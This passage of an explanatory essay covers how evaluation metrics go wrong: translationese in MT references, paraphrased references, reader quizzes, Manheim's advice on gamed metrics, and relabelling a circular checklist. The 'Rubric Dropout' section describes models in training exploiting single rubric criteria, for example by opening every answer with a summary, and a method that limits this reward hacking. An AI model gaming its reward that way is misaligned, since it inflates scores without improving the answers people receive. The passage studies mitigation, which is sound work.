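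This is slower than correcting a draft, so a metric that tolerates corrected drafts as references would be useful. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) suggests that metrics trained on human ratings might do so. But it simulated corrected drafts with machine translations in which no annotator had marked an error. That leaves out the mistakes a corrector overlooks, which seem to have caused much of the unfair advantage in the parsing experiment.

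### Paraphrasing the references

A reference translation written from scratch can still follow the wording of the original (translationese), so BLEU gives higher scores to machine translations that do the same. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell therefore had other linguists paraphrase the German references. When they simply asked for paraphrases of 100 sentences, the linguists made only minor changes. They then asked the linguists to change as much as possible without changing the meaning, by noting the key ideas, writing a new version without looking at the old one, and reworking any phrases that were still too similar.

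They used each reference to rank 22 translation systems by BLEU and compared the result with the ranking from human ratings.

| Reference used for BLEU | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 |
| Second, written from scratch | 0.76 |
| Both together | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second | 0.77 |

The differences are modest across all 22 systems, because any usable metric can separate the best from the worst. They matter more among the seven systems that people rated highest, where the best system ranked sixth when scored against the original reference and first when scored against its paraphrase. Using two ordinary references together was no better than using the second alone, probably because both had the same style.

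The paraphrases also changed what BLEU rewarded. With the original reference, the winning system's most frequent four-word match was the German for ", he said." (punctuation marks count as words). With the paraphrases, its most frequent matches included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the magnitude of an earthquake. Human raters judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the original references, even though the paraphrases were fairer for scoring. The raters may have favored the originals partly because a translation that follows the source text closely is easier to check.

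This bias can affect which systems people build. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020) compares two systems, one developed by checking each design decision against ordinary references and the other by checking against paraphrases. The second system scored 5.2 BLEU points lower on the ordinary references, but professional linguists rated its quality 4.72 out of 6, compared with 4.27 for the first, and preferred it for fluency in 63.8% of cases, compared with 27.2%. Only the first system combined the predictions of four models, because doing so raised the score on ordinary references by about 2 points but slightly lowered the score on paraphrases.

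Results on WMT's 2020 English-to-German test support the same conclusion. With an ordinary reference, BLEU ranked nine machine systems above another human translation. But WMT told participants that with a paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked both human translations above every system. One of those two may have scored higher because it was the text the linguists had paraphrased, so the other is better evidence.

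Paraphrasing a reference takes a second round of skilled work and doesn't correct its mistakes. If the reference gives the wrong date, a faithful paraphrase will too. Such mistakes matter more now that the best systems sometimes translate better than the people who write the references. According to the review of earlier research in *REBEAL*, nobody has shown that improving references or removing them consistently beats ordinary reference-based evaluation.

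*Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag et al., 2023) describes another approach, which is to build references from the systems' own translations and experts' ratings of them. This may replace some bad references with better ones, but it could also favour the systems whose wording ends up in the references.

### Measuring what happens to readers

The most direct repair is to measure an outcome outside the system, such as whether readers of a summary can answer questions about the article. System A's habits can improve that result only if they help readers.

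The quiz is difficult to run because it needs many readers. Suppose readers of one system's summaries answer 70% of the questions correctly and readers of another's answer 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs roughly 350 answers for each system, and more if each reader answers several questions. The team could run the quiz a few times a year and use the results to test a quicker checklist that it applies every day.

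Some bias can remain even then. If the quiz's author and all the systems overlook a trial's side effects, every system can score well on the quiz while its readers never learn about those side effects.

### Advice for metrics that people game

Most advice on designing metrics assumes that somebody will try to game them. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends using several metrics, keeping some secret, randomising their weights, reviewing them at planned intervals and imagining in advance how they could fail. He supports this advice with examples rather than experiments, and some of it does little to repair a circular metric.

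Hiding some of the outputs from the people who write the metric helps. Hiding the checklist from A's developers would leave the score at 80%, because that kind of secrecy prevents people from aiming at a metric, and the checklist fitted A on the day the team wrote it without anyone aiming for it. Weighting the items randomly would also leave the score at 80% on average, because every item is one of A's habits.

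Using several metrics helps if their errors are independent. Manheim warns that testing pupils in more subjects achieves nothing if they cheat in all of them. Similarly, five checklists based on A's summaries would all favour A. Extra metrics can also cover neglected parts of the goal. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art don't affect it.

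Choosing a metric after the work is finished prevents gaming but can cause circularity. Manheim says that designing measures completely afterwards "often involves justifying intuition or decisions already made." He would leave only part of the choice, such as the weights, until then, and preferably give it to someone not directly involved. The summarising team chose its entire metric itself after the work was finished.

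Planned reviews are useful even without an adversary, because systems and goals change. In each review, the team should check whether each criterion still serves the goal and compare the scores with the reader quiz results. If it checks only whether the summaries still meet the criteria, it will find that they do. A team that revises the checklist after reading new summaries needs another fresh batch to score.

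Manheim's most useful advice here may be to start with the system and the goals, and only then list possible measurements and ask what they fail to capture. Following this process, the team would have written down "informs the reader" before it counted any bullet points.

### Varying the criteria during training

A team that uses a rubric as a training reward can also vary which criteria count during training. *Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026, tested this on medical and science questions. At each training step, the program ignores a random share of the criteria for each question and scores all the model's answers to that question on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, earns a reward only some of the time.

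The stronger judge gave the largest model tested, which has 8 billion parameters, an average score late in training of 57.4 on science questions when the program dropped about half of the criteria, and 50.4 when it dropped none. On medical questions the scores were 30.1 and 28.2. The best scores during training were similar either way, so the method mainly slowed the later decline. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Nearly all of these results come from single runs.

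Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and the program drops each with a probability of one-half, it removes the requirement completely only one time in eight. Grouping the three and dropping the whole group removes it half the time. Grouping raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Randomly dropping rubric items during training cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. If no item rewards getting a trial's result right, training on a random selection of items won't reward it either, and neither will evaluation, which still uses the full rubric. If the summarising team trained A on half of its ten-item checklist at a time, it would reward five of A's habits at one step and a different five at the next. This dropout limits how strongly training can optimise for any one criterion, which helps if the rubric as a whole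 describes good work.

### Keeping the metric under another name

Sometimes the best repair is to keep the metric but stop calling it a measure of quality. The checklist measures resemblance to A, which is useful if the team wants to check whether an update has changed A's behaviour, as a regression test does for software, or wants a cheaper system that writes just like A. Resemblance is the wrong measure for choosing between A and B, rewarding a model in training or reporting on quality.

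Manheim suggests using some metrics to diagnose problems instead of to assign rewards. He compares them to a noise from a car engine, which is rarely enough to identify the fault but is a good reason to look for one.

A team that uses the metric to track system A over time should still take the baseline from fresh summaries, not the ones used to build the metric. If the team records the original summaries' 94% as A's normal score, next month's 80% will look like a serious decline, and someone will search for a fault that doesn't exist. If the ten features vary independently, chance typically moves the score of a new batch of 20 summaries by about 3 points either way, so a fall from 80% to 70% is worth investigating. A suitable label would be "similarity to system A in March; normal score 80%; not for comparing systems".

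A label alone may not prevent misuse. Manheim describes the Year 1 Phonics Check, a reading test for five- and six-year-olds in English schools, which began as a way to find children at risk of reading difficulties and soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. The team should also agree which decisions the score may influence, and keep it out of any table that ranks systems.
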